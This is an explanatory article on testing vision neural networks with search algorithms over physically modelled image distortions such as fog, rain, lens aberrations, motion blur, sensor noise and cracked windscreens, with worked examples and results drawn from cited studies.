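# Generating Realistic Test Images for Vision Neural Networks with Search Algorithms and Physical Constraints

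## Why vision networks are tested with distorted images

A vision neural network is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a prediction, such as the name of an object, the outline of every car in a street, or a steering angle. Engineers don't write its rules by hand. They fit its internal weights to a large set of example pictures, then count how often it is right on pictures kept out of the training. A harsher test takes pictures that the network already handles correctly, changes them the way fog, a dirty lens or a shaking camera would, and checks whether its answers are still correct. The trained model is the *network under test*, each original picture is a *seed image*, and the few numbers that define a change, such as fog density or exposure time, are the *distortion parameters*. In search-based testing, an algorithm tries many settings of these parameters and moves towards the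 ones that bring the network closest to an error. Physical constraints, which are limits that follow from how cameras form images, keep the search to distortions that real weather, optics, sensors and motion could cause. Testers hope that the failures found this way occur in use more often than those found by changing pixels freely.

### What a held-out test set misses

Held-out test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures. Accuracy on them estimates the probability that the network labels a picture from that source correctly, but it is a poor measure of performance in conditions that the source rarely contains. If ten of 10,000 test pictures show fog, a network that fails on all ten can still score 99.9%. Scoring those ten separately would reveal this failure, but ten pictures are too few to compare the network's accuracy in thin and thick fog, or in fog at noon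 and at dusk.

Training images may also come from a different setting than the one where the network is used. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, call this difference dataset shift and trace the robustness problem to it. The consequences showed in early accidents with automated cars, several of which Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) list in *DeepTest*. At a 2014 competition, a car's sensors missed street signs and lane markings in the rain. In 2016, a Tesla's camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, and the driver died.

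Photographing every driving condition is difficult because the combinations multiply. Five kinds of weather, four of light and three driving speeds make sixty combinations, each of which needs its own pictures. Tian and colleagues judged manual collection prohibitively expensive as the number of conditions grows. People must also label the pictures, which *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes as costly and labour-intensive. Labelling takes the most work for segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class, because an annotator has to trace each object. Distorting a seed image avoids most of this work. A computer can make a thousand foggy versions of one clear picture, and if the fog doesn't change the correct answer, the original label applies to all of them.

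### Who says what the right answer is

Software testers call a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect a *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is that many programs have no such procedure, or only a slow and expensive one in which a person checks each output. The problem is severe for vision networks because no specification defines which arrangements of pixels make a pedestrian. A person must ultimately judge what each new picture shows, and a search may produce tens of thousands of them.

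*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way round the problem for ordinary programs. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points x and y in a network of two-way roads. In a large network, it is hard to check that the path the program returns, of length p, is the shortest. But the tester can run the program again from y to x. If the new path does not also have length p, the program has a bug. This rule is a *metamorphic relation*, which states how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives another example, sin(−x) = −sin(x).

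The idea is useful because, as *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) points out, a tester can establish a violation without knowing the correct output for either input. A violation is evidence of a fault, but the absence of violations doesn't show that the network is correct. A useless classifier that labels every image "cat" would satisfy every rule that the label should stay the same.

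In the standard example for image classification, given in *MarMot* (2023), slightly brightening an image should hardly change the network's output. In symbols, the rule is f(T(x, θ)) = f(x), where T is the distortion and θ its parameters. Because the network classified the seed image x correctly, f(x) equals the human label y, so a violation of the rule is a wrong answer as well as an inconsistency.

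For segmentation, the rule must cover the whole map of labels. In *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025) write it as F(T(X, θ)) ≈ Y, where F is the network, T is a distortion with settings θ, and Y is the correct map for the original picture X. After a small change in brightness or a little added noise, the pixels of a car should still carry the label "car". The match is only approximate because a few boundary pixels will always move. Testers usually measure agreement by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and correct regions divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. If the distortion is a rotation, the tester must rotate Y as well.

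Relations can also be looser than equality. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes a pattern in which the output for the changed input only has to be a subset of the original output. This would suit an object detector in thickening fog, which is allowed to miss the most distant cars but should not report new ones.

### Close, valid, possible and likely

Much of the research on fragile networks concerns a different sort of changed picture, the *adversarial example*. It is an input that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error, usually by solving

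maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and δ contains a separate adjustment for each pixel. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the whole change. It is often the largest change to any one pixel, in which case an ε of 8 means that no pixel's brightness changes by more than 8 of its 255 steps. Attacks commonly solve the problem by following the network's gradients.

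*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) contrasts this worst case with an average. It defines *corruption robustness* as the expected accuracy of a classifier f on corrupted images c(x), where each corruption c, such as snow or blur, occurs with roughly its real-world frequency. Searching under physical constraints combines the attacker's search for a worst case with this kind of distortion. The search maximises the loss L(f(T(x, θ)), y) over all distortion parameters θ in a permitted set Θ. For fog, this may mean choosing two or three numbers, whereas the attacker chooses hundreds of thousands.

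Whether a failure from either problem matters depends on properties of the picture that people often run together.

An image is *close* to its seed if their pixel values differ little. Mzoughi and colleagues measure this by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the largest possible pixel value with the error the distortion adds. They reject any image below 20 decibels, where the typical (root-mean-square) error is a tenth of the full brightness range. Brightening a whole picture by 26 of 255 steps narrowly fails this test, although viewers would still recognise everything in it. A black square that hides the only pedestrian always passes if it covers less than 1% of the picture.

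So closeness is a poor guide to whether an image is *valid*, meaning that it belongs to the network's task and people can still recognise its correct label. The brightened picture is valid, but the pixels under the square no longer show what their old label describes. An image can also be valid without being close to any seed. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) presents ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs, rather than distorted copies of other images, that classifiers get wrong and should be able to get right.

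An image is *physically possible* if the real scene and camera could produce it, however rarely. Fog thick enough to hide a stop sign is physically possible, but the resulting image is an invalid test of sign recognition because no driver could read the sign either. An image can also be valid but physically impossible. For example, adding a faint shadow that falls from a lamp post towards the visible sun makes a sunlit street scene impossible, but the image stays close to the seed and a viewer can still name every object.

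Testers also need to consider how *likely* an image is to occur in use, which is a separate question from whether it is possible. Random sensor noise could in principle match the adversarial noise that an attacker computed, but the odds are so small that no tester should plan for it. A low sun on a wet windscreen, by contrast, may occur on any winter commute. Likelihood also varies with the place. Frost on the lens matters for a bus in Oslo but hardly at all for one in Singapore. Judging likelihood takes data on how often the conditions occur, which neither a limit on pixel change nor a good physical model provides.

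### From fixed benchmarks to search

The first widely used tests of this kind did not use search. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the validation pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition. The types cover noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, and each is applied at five set severities, which gives 75 versions of every picture. To score a network on one type, such as fog, they added up its error rates over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mean of these scores over all 15 types, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

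In the 2019 results, error on clean pictures fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50, a later design, and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7. But the improvement disappeared once each network's clean error was subtracted. Although the newer networks made fewer mistakes overall, distortion reduced their accuracy about as much as it had for older ones. In 2021, Basart reported training methods that cut mCE by more than 23 points. The test format is still used, but mCE still gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, so it ranks networks but doesn't measure how often any of them would fail in a given place.

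DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues built in 2017, went a step further and combined distortions. It had nine image transformations, including brightness, rotation, blur, rain and fog, and its targets were three networks from an open competition in predicting steering angles. Since a car can safely steer a little differently, the authors put a tolerance into their metamorphic relation:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE.

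In this formula θ̂ is the human driver's angle, θₜ the network's angle for the transformed picture, and MSE the network's mean squared error on the original pictures. At λ = 5 they reported 6,339 errors and, after looking through the images, judged 130 of them to be false alarms.

The total should be treated with some caution. For the simple transformations, such as blur and shear, the count at one filter setting was 23,391 with λ = 1, 330 with λ = 5 and 3 with λ = 10, so it depends heavily on how much deviation the tester allows. Also, 4,112 of the 6,339 errors came from a single network, Rambo, in fog. Rambo may have been weak in fog, or the synthetic fog, made with Photoshop filters, may have changed the images in ways that real fog does not. The researchers acknowledged that their rain and fog might not be exactly reproducible in reality. They also noted that the relation breaks down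 for large rotations, because the original steering angle may no longer be correct when a road scene is rotated by 30 degrees.

DeepTest used a simple search that kept combinations of distortions if they raised *neuron coverage*, the share of the network's units that respond above a threshold, on the theory that new activity means new behaviour. The search did not target failures, and Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) note in *TestifAI* that higher coverage is not necessarily associated with finding more errors.

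The more direct approach is to score each candidate by how badly the network does on it and search with a *metaheuristic*, a general search procedure that needs only a score for each candidate. Here a candidate is a list of distortion parameters, and its score is called its *fitness*. The procedure proposes some candidates and uses their scores to decide what to try next. Mzoughi and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by selection, crossover and mutation. A metaheuristic doesn't need gradients, so it can be used when a chain of image filters produces the fog or when the tester can see only the network's answers. However, it can miss the worst case, and failures may exist even if it finds none.

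The main argument for searching is that there are too many combinations of distortions to test them all. Arif and colleagues calculate that three distortions at six levels each (including "none") give 216 combinations, or 916 if the order of application matters. Fifteen distortions at six levels would give about 470 billion. Testing each distortion separately is not enough, because distortions can interact. A network that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate distortions would be right about 50% of the time under all three if their effects were independent, but nobody knows beforehand whether they are. A lane detector might cope with fog and motion blur separately but fail when both are present.

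Arif and colleagues use prediction to avoid testing every combination of distortions. They run every test with one or two distortions and train a second model to estimate the results for three and four, with an aggregate error below 7% and 60–80% fewer runs of the network. This is a good way to measure a network's average performance across a range of conditions. A search instead looks for the combination and intensities of distortions that make the network fail on a particular image. It can concentrate its few thousand trials near settings that already give poor results, and it can settle on a fog density between two levels of a fixed grid.

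If the fitness function rewards only the network's error, the densest fog will usually score highest, and the search will return grey rectangles on which any network or person would fail.

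## Physical models of how images are degraded

Physical models give a tester parameters that can be measured, such as visibility in metres, which weather stations record. This makes it easier to decide where the search should stop than if fog density were an arbitrary number from 0 to 1. Each model covers one part of the path that light takes from the scene to the image file. Light first passes through the air, where fog and rain scatter it, then through a windscreen or lens cover and anything stuck to it, and then through the lens, which never focuses it perfectly. The sensor collects the light for some milliseconds, during which things may move, and measures it with a random error. A processor then turns the measurements into a picture.

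A tester can also copy what a fault looks like without modelling its cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) offers 41 camera routines that do this, with four grades of severity. This approach works even for faults that nobody can model well, but the grades don't correspond to quantities in a weather record or on a data sheet.

### Fog

Fog changes a picture in two ways. Its droplets scatter an object's light out of the camera's line of sight, and they scatter daylight into it. The standard model, which goes back to work by Koschmieder in 1924, has one term for each:

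I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd).

J is a pixel's brightness in clear air, and I is its brightness in fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The atmospheric light A is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it. The distance to the object is d, and the extinction coefficient β measures how dense the fog is. Every metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so t falls exponentially with distance.

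Weather stations report visibility, so the tester has to convert it to β. The World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility* defines the meteorological optical range V as the distance over which air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives β ≈ 3/V, so for a visibility of 100 m, β is about 0.030 per metre. If a dark car 50 m away has J = 0.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and A is 0.8, then t = exp(−0.030 × 50) ≈ 0.22 and I = 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.78 ≈ 0.67, which makes the car look light grey. A pale number plate on the car, with J = 0.7, comes out at 0.78, so the difference between plate and car shrinks from 0.5 to 0.11.

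The range for V can come from weather records. Most British stations have automatic sensors that measure the optical range directly, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*. Fog is defined as visibility below 1 km, so β is at least 0.003. The range for A has to come from photographs. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, analysed more than 2,000 daytime pictures of real fog and found an average brightness of 0.64 in one collection and 0.86 in another. So 0.8 is a reasonable choice, though some individual pictures will fall outside the range between these two averages. The red, green and blue values were nearly equal because fog droplets are large enough to scatter all colours about equally, whereas simulators that take A from a clear sky produce blue fog.

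Not everyone follows the 5% convention. Koschmieder proposed 2% as the smallest contrast an observer can detect, and *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) uses that figure, which gives β = 3.912/V. Its fog is therefore 31% thicker than the WMO's at the same nominal visibility, and the car at 50 m comes out at 0.72. An arithmetic error has nearly as large an effect in *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025), which applies the 5% rule to a visibility of 100 m and gets β = 0.0375 instead of 0.030.

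Such differences can decide whether a system fails. Hefny and colleagues tested ORB-SLAM3, a program that estimates a camera's position by following distinctive points from frame to frame, on a street sequence with simulated darkness and fog. Its typical position error rose from 0.3 m at a visibility of 24 m to 28 m at a visibility of 21 m. By the 5% convention, the same two fogs have visibilities of about 18 and 16 m, so a tester who looked up 21 m in a weather record that uses this convention would pick a thinner fog than the one that caused the failure.

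The distance d is the hardest input to get because an ordinary photograph doesn't record it. Mohamed and Huang estimate it with Depth Pro, a network that predicts distances from a single picture. On a standard set of driving images, 81% of its estimates were within 25% of the laser measurements. If it places the car at 62 m instead of 50 m, I rises from 0.67 to 0.71, which is tolerable. A competing method that fills in the gaps between laser points got 97% within the same margin, but it placed the sky 40 to 50 m away. In 100 m fog, about a quarter of the sky's own light would then still reach the camera, leaving a patch of clear sky above a fogged street. *Simulating Refractive Distortions* instead assumes that distance grows evenly from zero at the bottom of the picture to 160 m at the top. This is roughly right on an open road, but a lorry just ahead would fade towards its roof because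 the model treats higher points as farther away.

Even with exact distances, the equation describes an idealised fog. It uses one β for the whole scene, although real fog drifts in banks, which Hefny and colleagues can imitate by varying β in a random pattern. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) computes β from the size and concentration of the droplets but still uses the same exponential law. According to WMO, Koschmieder's relationship also requires uniform lighting along the whole line of sight. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which many later simulators follow, treats a constant A as generally valid only by day. At night, lamps and headlights illuminate some of the fog and leave the rest dark, so the failure of ORB-SLAM3 between 24 and 21 m was found under conditions that suit the model less well.

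The equation adds amounts of light, but image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so applying it directly to the stored values gives the wrong result. If the 0.2 and 0.8 above are values from an ordinary sRGB file, converting them to light, adding the fog and converting back gives 0.72 instead of 0.67.

### Rain, drops and dirt

Falling rain requires two models because distant drops are too small to make out and act like thin fog, while near ones appear as streaks. Hefny and colleagues derive both effects from the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour. A particle simulator calculates where the streaks fall for a given camera, and a database of streak images provides their shapes.

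*GSRAIN* (2026) bases the size, speed and number of raindrops on measured rainfall and adds them to reconstructed street scenes. In a scene of one crossing, the object detector YOLO26n recognised a truck with a confidence of 0.63 in dry weather. Its confidence fell to 0.41 as the rain increased, and at 8.5 mm/h the detector labelled the truck a car. This is a single example, but heavy rain of 8.5 mm/h is fairly common.

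Even when the rain is real water, its stated intensity can be wrong. Carmakers test sensors in halls and outdoor fields where nozzles make the rain, and *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports that a research project measured about 31 mm/h in one outdoor field at a nominal 50 mm/h. A simulation tuned to match pictures from that field, and labelled with the nominal intensity, would show too little rain for its label.

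A drop on the glass acts as a small lens. It bends light from the scene behind it, so the image inside the drop appears upside down. *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) collected photographs of this effect by spraying water on a glass plate 5 to 25 cm in front of the camera. A simulator needs each drop's position, size and shape, and, for video, its movement. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) treats drops as particles that cling, drift and slide from frame to frame, but draws them as semi-transparent streaks, which leaves out most of the bending of light.

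Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024), in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, measured how a single real drop on a windscreen affects pedestrian detection. They laid the windscreen flat to keep drops in place, put one in front of a pedestrian's image, and ran a detector. Without a drop, the detector's confidence was above 95%. With drops wider than about 3 mm, it fell below 80%, the threshold at which the system counts a pedestrian as detected. The sharpness of a test edge dropped steeply at about 2 mm. The team measured the drops by hand, and its members work for a glass company and a maker of thermal cameras, which the paper recommends. But the size of the effect is plausible, and it suggests that a search should be free to choose a drop's position as well as its size.

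Dirt is simpler to simulate because it mostly blocks light. A common model blends the scene J with the dirt's colour D to give the image I = (1 − α)J + αD, where α is the dirt's opacity. Hefny and colleagues use dark, soft-edged spots that stay in the same place throughout a video, as real mud would. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) scatters patches over a 10 × 10 grid and makes them stronger where the picture is bright.

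The soft edges have a physical reason. When a camera focuses on the far distance, a point at distance d spreads into a disc of width

b = f²/(N·d),

where f is the focal length and N the f-number, which is the focal length divided by the width of the aperture. Consider a 6 mm lens at f/2 in front of pixels 6 micrometres wide. A speck on glass 5 cm away spreads over 0.36 mm, or 60 pixels, while a point on a pedestrian 10 m away spreads over a third of a pixel. A small crisp speck in a simulated picture is therefore wrong for this camera.

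### Defocus and imperfect lenses

If heat or a knock shifts the focus, the whole scene blurs. Simulators usually replace each point with an even disc whose width is the only parameter. Real lenses spread light in more complicated ways. *Coma* gives a point a tail like a comet's, *astigmatism* stretches it in one direction, and many lenses bend red and blue light by different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes.

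The general tool for all of these is the *point spread function*, the small patch of light that a lens makes from a single point. To blur a picture, the simulator replaces every pixel with a copy of this patch, scaled by the pixel's brightness, and adds the copies up. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, obtain the patches from the shape of the light wave as it leaves the lens. In a perfect lens that wave is part of a sphere. They write the departure from it as

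W = λ · Σ AᵢZᵢ,

where λ is the wavelength, each Zᵢ is a standard error shape (one for defocus, two for coma, and so on) and Aᵢ is the amount of that shape. A Fourier transform turns W into a point spread function, so the amounts Aᵢ can serve as distortion parameters.

To get realistic values, Müller and colleagues traced rays through the published designs of 718 lenses and picked 100 that cover the whole range of quality. They ran more than 70 vision networks on pictures with the resulting blur, matched in strength to the usual disc blur. The networks' accuracy varied considerably between blur types, and accuracy under disc blur only weakly predicted accuracy under the others. A tester who uses disc blur alone may therefore pick the wrong network as the more robust one. However, the designs are for photographic lenses in their ideal state, and car cameras have cheaper lenses that age. Lenses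 also blur more towards the corners, so using one patch for the whole picture is an approximation.

### Movement during the exposure

A sensor adds up all the light that arrives while the exposure lasts. If a point moves across the picture in that time, it leaves a smear. For sideways movement its length in pixels is

s = f·v·T/d,

with the focal length f in pixels, the speed v, the exposure time T and the distance d. At 10 m/s, an object 10 m away moves 0.1 m during a 10 ms exposure, and a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns this into a smear of 1,000 × 0.1/10 = 10 pixels. The same object at 50 m would smear by 2 pixels. A filter that blurs the whole picture equally is therefore wrong for a moving car, though it is nearly right for a camera that turns on the spot, since turning smears near and far things alike.

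When a car drives straight ahead, objects in the camera image move outwards from the point the car is heading for. Hefny and colleagues model the resulting blur by calculating how far the car travels during the exposure, finding where the point shown at each pixel would end up in the image, and blurring along the line between the two positions. At 50 km/h with a 50 ms exposure, the car covers 0.69 m. A point 10 m ahead and 300 pixels from the centre then smears by about 22 pixels, while a point at the centre does not smear. They assume that nothing else in the scene moves, so the model understates the smear on an oncoming car. They also assume that the sensor records all rows at once, but many cheap sensors read them one after another, which makes lamp posts lean in the image when the car passes them.

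### Sensor noise and processing

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next by about √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is thus N/√N = √N, and four times the light only makes the picture twice as clean. The electronics add an error of their own, the *read noise* r, and the ratio becomes

SNR = N/√(N + r²).

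Here N is the number of electrons, because only some photons release one in the sensor. Data sheets commonly list r, the share of photons that the sensor converts, and the largest number of electrons a pixel can hold. Suppose a pixel can hold at most 10,000 electrons. In daylight, a mid-grey pixel holds 5,000, and the random error is 1.4% of that, or under 2 of the 255 brightness steps. At dusk, with a hundredth of the light and the same exposure, the pixel holds 50. If the camera amplifies the picture to its daylight brightness, the error is 18 steps, before adding any read noise.

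*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) lists both Gaussian and Poisson noise among 38 kinds of image change from earlier research. Photon noise follows a Poisson distribution, so its spread increases with the brightness of the pixel. Gaussian noise of one fixed strength approximates read noise fairly well, but in a daylight picture it puts too much noise in the shadows compared with the highlights.

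The processor also changes the noise. Most colour sensors record only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. It usually also smooths out noise and compresses the file. These steps turn independent pixel errors into soft blotches several pixels wide, which are missing when simulated noise is added to a finished picture. Compression is easier to reproduce accurately because a tester can run a real encoder. Hefny and colleagues re-encode their videos with a standard H.264 encoder at bitrates from 5 down to 0.3 megabits per second.

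The order of the steps also matters. In a camera, noise is added after motion blur, so a tester who adds noise first and then applies a 10-pixel blur leaves only about a third of the noise. The seed image is a photograph, so it also contains noise and processing from its own camera. Simulated fog with t = 0.22 reduces that noise along with the detail, so the foggy picture will be less noisy than a real photograph of fog unless the tester adds fresh noise.

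### Where the ranges come from

A model with correct units can still get absurd settings. The table lists the values that several works use and what they rest on.

| Distortion | Parameter | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility | 50–300 m (Mohamed and Huang) | Weather definitions for the unit, judgement for the limits |
| Rain | Rainfall rate | 3–200 mm/h (Hefny and colleagues) | Weather services' categories |
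| Motion blur | Speed | 30–120 km/h (Hefny and colleagues) | Typical road speeds |
| Motion blur | Exposure time | 33–100 ms (Hefny and colleagues) | Chosen for the experiment |
| Aberrations | Point spread function | 100 lenses (Müller and colleagues) | Optical designs |
| Dirt | Opacity α | 0.1–0.3 (*Occluded nuScenes*) | Judgement |

The exposure times show how easily unrealistic values can be included. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can expose each one for at most 33 ms, so the settings above 33 ms would need a slower camera. In daylight, most cameras expose for far less. A camera's data sheet would give its exposure limits, and the lighting where it is used would narrow them further.

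Papers differ widely on what counts as "heavy" fog. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) uses the term for a visibility of 300 to 500 m. Mohamed and Huang regard anything above 300 m as mild haze that ordinary cameras can manage, while in the night tests by Hefny and colleagues "heavy" means 20 m. Two networks that "withstand heavy fog" may therefore have been tested in fogs whose thickness differs by a factor of 15 or more. Papers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting visibility in metres and stating the threshold they used.

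When a distortion has no physical unit, researchers set its limit by eye. Lambertenghi and colleagues increased each distortion until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This is a sensible way to keep images valid, but it doesn't show that a camera would produce them.

### Cracked glass

There are hardly any records of cracks to draw on. Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari (2024), in *Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples*, gathered 65 photographs of broken glass from a stock-image site and simulated the rest. Their simulator scatters 100,000 random points over the glass and joins them into a mesh of triangles. It then picks a point of impact, a direction and a force. Stress passes from the impact to each neighbouring point in proportion to the cosine of the angle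 between the blow and the line to that neighbour, so points straight ahead receive the most. The crack moves to the neighbour under the greatest stress, and the calculation repeats from there until the stress drops to a threshold. The program draws the path as an image, with wider lines where the stress was higher, and lays it over an ordinary photograph.

They also trained a network to emulate the simulator. ResNet34, a standard image network, learned from 10,000 simulated cracks to estimate the physical settings behind a picture, such as the force and the point of impact. A generator makes crack pictures from random numbers. During training, it is penalised when a third network can distinguish its pictures from simulated ones, and when ResNet34's estimates for its pictures fall outside the permitted settings. The emulator produces low-resolution pictures that resemble the simulator's output,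 without calculating any stress. By their own measure, these pictures were less like real cracks than the simulated ones were.

To test the effect, the team ran the object detector YOLOv8 on KITTI, a street-scene dataset, and counted only objects that lay within the cracks. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5.

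| Object | No crack | Real cracks | Simulated | Emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 59.0 | 50.7 | 57.7 | 44.5 |
| Truck | 12.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 33.3 |
| Pedestrian | 25.6 | 69.7 | 17.8 | 83.1 |

Car scores fall, as expected, but by only about one point with simulated cracks and eight with real ones. Real cracks nearly tripled the score for pedestrians. The team calls this counter-intuitive and, in later work, points to a car that its detector recognised with more confidence through a crack (0.92 against 0.75), apparently because the crack gave the car a clear edge. But some of the change may come from comparing different pedestrians, because each of the three types of crack covers different objects and all three are compared with the same "no crack" score. The truck score for emulated cracks is exactly 33.33 at all three overlap thresholds that the team tried, which suggests that it is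 based on very few trucks.

*Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, a revised study that Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari published at a 2026 conference, drops the emulator and improves the drawing. It uses 10,000 points, spreads stress to all neighbours, and connects the stressed points with a minimum spanning tree (the shortest set of links that joins them all), which adds side cracks. It then calculates how light reflects from each crack and blurs the result, since the glass is too close to be in focus. Each picture takes about 1.6 seconds. Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari also filmed traffic through a real coin-sized crack in a windscreen. In that footage, YOLOv8 missed a car in one frame and detected one that wasn't there in another.

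On BDD100K, another driving dataset, a different detector's score for pedestrians fell from 66.5 to 54.3 with real cracks and to 26.0 with simulated ones. If the stock-site photographs are a fair standard, the simulation was too mild for cars on KITTI and much too harsh for pedestrians on BDD100K. The KITTI scores for simulated cracks are identical to the 2024 scores even though the simulator had changed, so they probably come from the old version.

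The force has no real unit either. Prabhakar and colleagues give it as 1,000 "units" in 2024 and 500 in 2026. Hefny and colleagues, who built the published code into their own test suite, label the same parameter in newtons and vary it from 300 to 600. Neither team reports breaking glass with a known force to check the scale.

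## Turning physical knowledge into limits on the search

A search guided only by the network's score can produce images that mean nothing to people. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) evolved pictures from random noise, using the network's confidence that a picture belonged to a given class as the fitness. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, within 50 generations every run produced pictures that looked nothing like digits but got at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. Its median confidence after 20,000 generations was only 21.59%, but for 45 classes it still gave pictures of static at least 99% confidence.

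In these runs, each candidate was a list of every pixel's value. The team then tried candidates that were small functions, which calculate a pixel's colour from its position and so tend to produce stripes, symmetrical shapes and repeated motifs. With the same fitness measure, AlexNet's median confidence reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations. The pictures were still unrecognisable, though some contained a feature of their class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Changing how candidates represented images changed both the kind of picture produced and how often the search succeeded.

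### Encoding a distortion as a short list of numbers

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values. If each value has 256 levels, the number of possible pictures has about 362,500 digits, and nearly all of them look like random noise. Searching over eight distortion parameters with 100 levels each instead leaves 10¹⁶ candidates. That is still too many to try them all, but each one is a distorted version of a real photograph.

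Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2022) chose to search over distortions for this reason in *DiverGet*, which looks for satellite and aerial images on which a network and its compressed version disagree. These images have hundreds of colour bands, so a search over pixel values would have been even larger than for ordinary photographs. They also point out that a tester can store the short list of distortions instead of the image, and can later count which distortions cause the most failures. But the search finds only failures that its distortion models can express, so a search over fog and blur will miss failures caused by a cracked windscreen.

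A candidate for a street scene might be (120, 0.8, 4, 0.3, 0.6, 3, 50, 8), representing a visibility of 120 m, an atmospheric light of 0.8, rain of 4 mm/h, a drop 30% of the way across the windscreen and 60% of the way down, a drop width of 3 mm, a speed of 50 km/h and an exposure of 8 ms. Many encodings add an on/off switch for each distortion so that the search can omit it. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta et al., 2026) uses six switches and six parameters, including a rotation of up to 5° either way and a sideways shift of up to 3%.

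The choice of variable affects how evenly the search covers the possible images. If a mutation increases visibility in fog from 50 to 60 m, the share of light that arrives from a car 50 m away rises from 5% to 8%. The same 10 m step from 290 to 300 m raises it only from 60% to 61%, which is too small a change to notice. Equal steps in the extinction coefficient β spread the candidates more evenly, and no fog is simply β = 0.

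An encoding can also accidentally allow impossible images. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) divides the picture into areas and changes the brightness, contrast or blur of each one separately. This lets the search concentrate on the part that matters, but ordinary lenses and clouds don't brighten one area and blur the next with a sharp border between them.

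### The order of the distortions

The result of combining most distortions depends on their order. For a pixel of brightness 0.4, adding 0.2 and then multiplying the contrast by 1.5 gives 0.9, while the opposite order gives 0.8. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much the order matters to an attacker. They combined changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation with small pixel changes, and used an algorithm to learn the most harmful order. The learned order raised the attacks' success rate, compared with a random order, by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and by 7% on ImageNet.

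Some encodings let the search choose the order of operations. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019), a candidate is a sequence of operations with their strengths, such as "brightness, +6%", and a mutation replaces some of them. That is reasonable for photo edits, which a person could make in any order, but a camera's distortions occur in a fixed order. *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, 2018) applies colour fringes and blur from the lens first, then exposure and noise from the sensor, and finally the colour shift from the processor. Five distortions have 120 possible orders, so a search that is free to choose may find a failure that depends on an order no camera has.

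### Why separate ranges are not enough

The simplest limit is a range for each parameter. Ranges are quick to check, and most search software accepts them. When weather records or data sheets don't supply the numbers, testers have set the ranges in other ways. *DeepEvolution* (2019) sets them by hand so that the picture keeps its meaning. Haj Yahmed and colleagues start from the full range and narrow it if the distorted images have a low peak signal-to-noise ratio, which keeps the images close to the seed. Carlson and colleagues wanted better training pictures, so they widened their ranges step by step and kept those that looked realistic and produced the best car detector. Neither of these last two methods shows which distortions a particular camera can produce.

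A more basic weakness of separate ranges is that they allow every combination of the values inside them, while physical causes often link parameters. Exposure time, for example, affects both noise and motion blur. Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions*, call the two "dual corruptions" because changing the exposure to reduce one increases the other.

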